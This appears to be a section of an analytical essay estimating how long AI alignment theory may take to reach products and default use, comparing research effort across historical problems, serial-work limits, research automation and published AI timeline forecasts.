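The 2026 post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares problems by person-years of work. The last column below divides its totals by the length of each period.

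| Problem | Period | Person-years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | 75–150 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | 48,000–54,000 |
| P versus NP, a famous open problem about computation | Since 1971 | 3,000–6,000, unsolved | 55–110 |
| AI safety and alignment | Since 2001 | 3,600–27,000, unfinished | 140–1,100 |

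Alignment was 25 years old in 2026, but it is much older when measured by effort. The low estimate puts it where steam-engine safety was in about 1870, after 170 years, when the main ideas were in place but most of the detailed work remained. The high estimate puts it at about 1895 or later, when steam engines were nearly safe. The post describes alignment as probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, and its rough guess is that researchers are 10% to 20% of the way there.

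The totals are very rough. They come from AI models' estimates, and some of the models' ranges for alignment didn't overlap. They also cover all safety work, much of it experiments on current models. Far fewer people work on theory. *PSA* names only ARC, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals as working directly on aligning superintelligence. A commenter using a broader definition estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work.

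Effort is also a poor measure when extra people can't speed up the work. Soares argues this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years of serial work, so the total can't fall below 25 years however many people join. He thinks theoretical work is more serial than experiments on current systems, because a field may need a new generation of researchers to replace concepts that were slightly wrong.

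If he is right, elapsed years are the better measure for theory, and hiring does little to shorten a lag. P versus NP gives his view some support because, according to the post, few people are qualified to work on it and the work would be difficult to scale up. But the numbers in his model are invented, and nobody has measured how much of alignment theory has to be done in sequence.

### Whether AI will shorten the lag

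Lags may be shorter for alignment theory partly because few companies build the most advanced models. Public-key cryptography had to spread through millions of websites before most people used it. A method that three or four AI developers adopted could reach most users within months.

Concentration also lets one company block a method, as when OpenAI decided not to release Aaronson's watermark. Outsiders may be unable to test their ideas, because Resolution's researchers expect developers to withhold some of their most advanced models from organisations without strong security. The researchers also believe that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models.

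Automation is the second reason. Resolution plans to use AI systems heavily. Its researchers argue that theory suits automation because proofs screen out false progress better than experiments do, and they cite a recent AI result that disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Resolution also plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes its first funding as $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

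Faster thinking could also answer Soares's point about serial work. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company gets 900 times the labour, but work that has to happen in sequence goes only 30 times as fast. At that speed, the 25 serial years in Soares's model would take 10 months if no step had to wait for an experiment or a human decision.

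That condition may well fail. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers one case in which limits on parallel work slow the gains from automated research, and another in which they prevent an explosion in progress. Christiano expects AI systems to have their own trouble working in parallel over a short period. He also warns that the systems' conceptual research may remain superficial, and that people may not be able to judge unfamiliar solutions quickly enough to rely on them.

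Resolution's own researchers give the other main reply, that proof is only one stage. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems can't yet judge which theorems are worth proving as well as the best human researchers can. Alignment has no precise statement like the one that came with the Erdős problem, so a system that can prove almost anything still needs somebody to tell it what to prove.

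The nine theories suggest how much time automated mathematics could save. If AI removed all the time between a first idea and an efficient construction, the median lag to a first product would fall from 26 years to 9, and the median lag to default use from 41 to 26. In the remaining years, people write software, agree on standards and persuade others to switch. Having few developers could shorten those years too, but proving theorems faster would not.

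### Setting the lags against forecasts of advanced AI

Whether these lags are too long depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasts differ by more than 20 years. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, assuming advanced AI arrives before 2100. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute used a demanding end event, AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

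The next table uses the nine theories' lags, measured from a correct definition. It weights each theory equally and handles the unfinished cases with the survival method. The first row assumes that the 2018 definition of debate is correct and that no product relies on it yet.

| When the definition arrives | First product by 2028 | First product by 2032 | First product by 2050 | Default use by 2028 | Default use by 2032 | Default use by 2050 |
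|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14% | 29% | 86% | 0% | 11% | 39% |
| 2026 | 11% | 11% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 2036 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

These percentages are too high because all nine theories reached a product. If only half of comparable theories ever do, the 78% in the second row becomes 39%. The percentages come from research done at human speed in other fields, so anyone who expects automation to speed up research greatly would raise them.

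A theory has almost no chance of being in default use by the earliest dates under any of the three assumptions. For 2050, the result depends mostly on when researchers agree on a definition. If they agree in 2036 instead of 2026, the chance of a first product by 2050 falls from 78% to 44%.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI systems make its work obsolete. His end event is a research success, which is closer to an efficient construction than to a first product, so his figure can't be compared directly with those in the table. He also thinks that if the bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which would make it an unusually quick case to score.

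He thinks there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and that people could then delay it by months or years, but probably not decades. He thinks a four-year delay would be very challenging and is less likely than not. If 2018 is the right start date for debate, moving the deadline from 2028 to 2032 would raise its chance of a first product from 14% to 29% and its chance of default use from zero to 11%.
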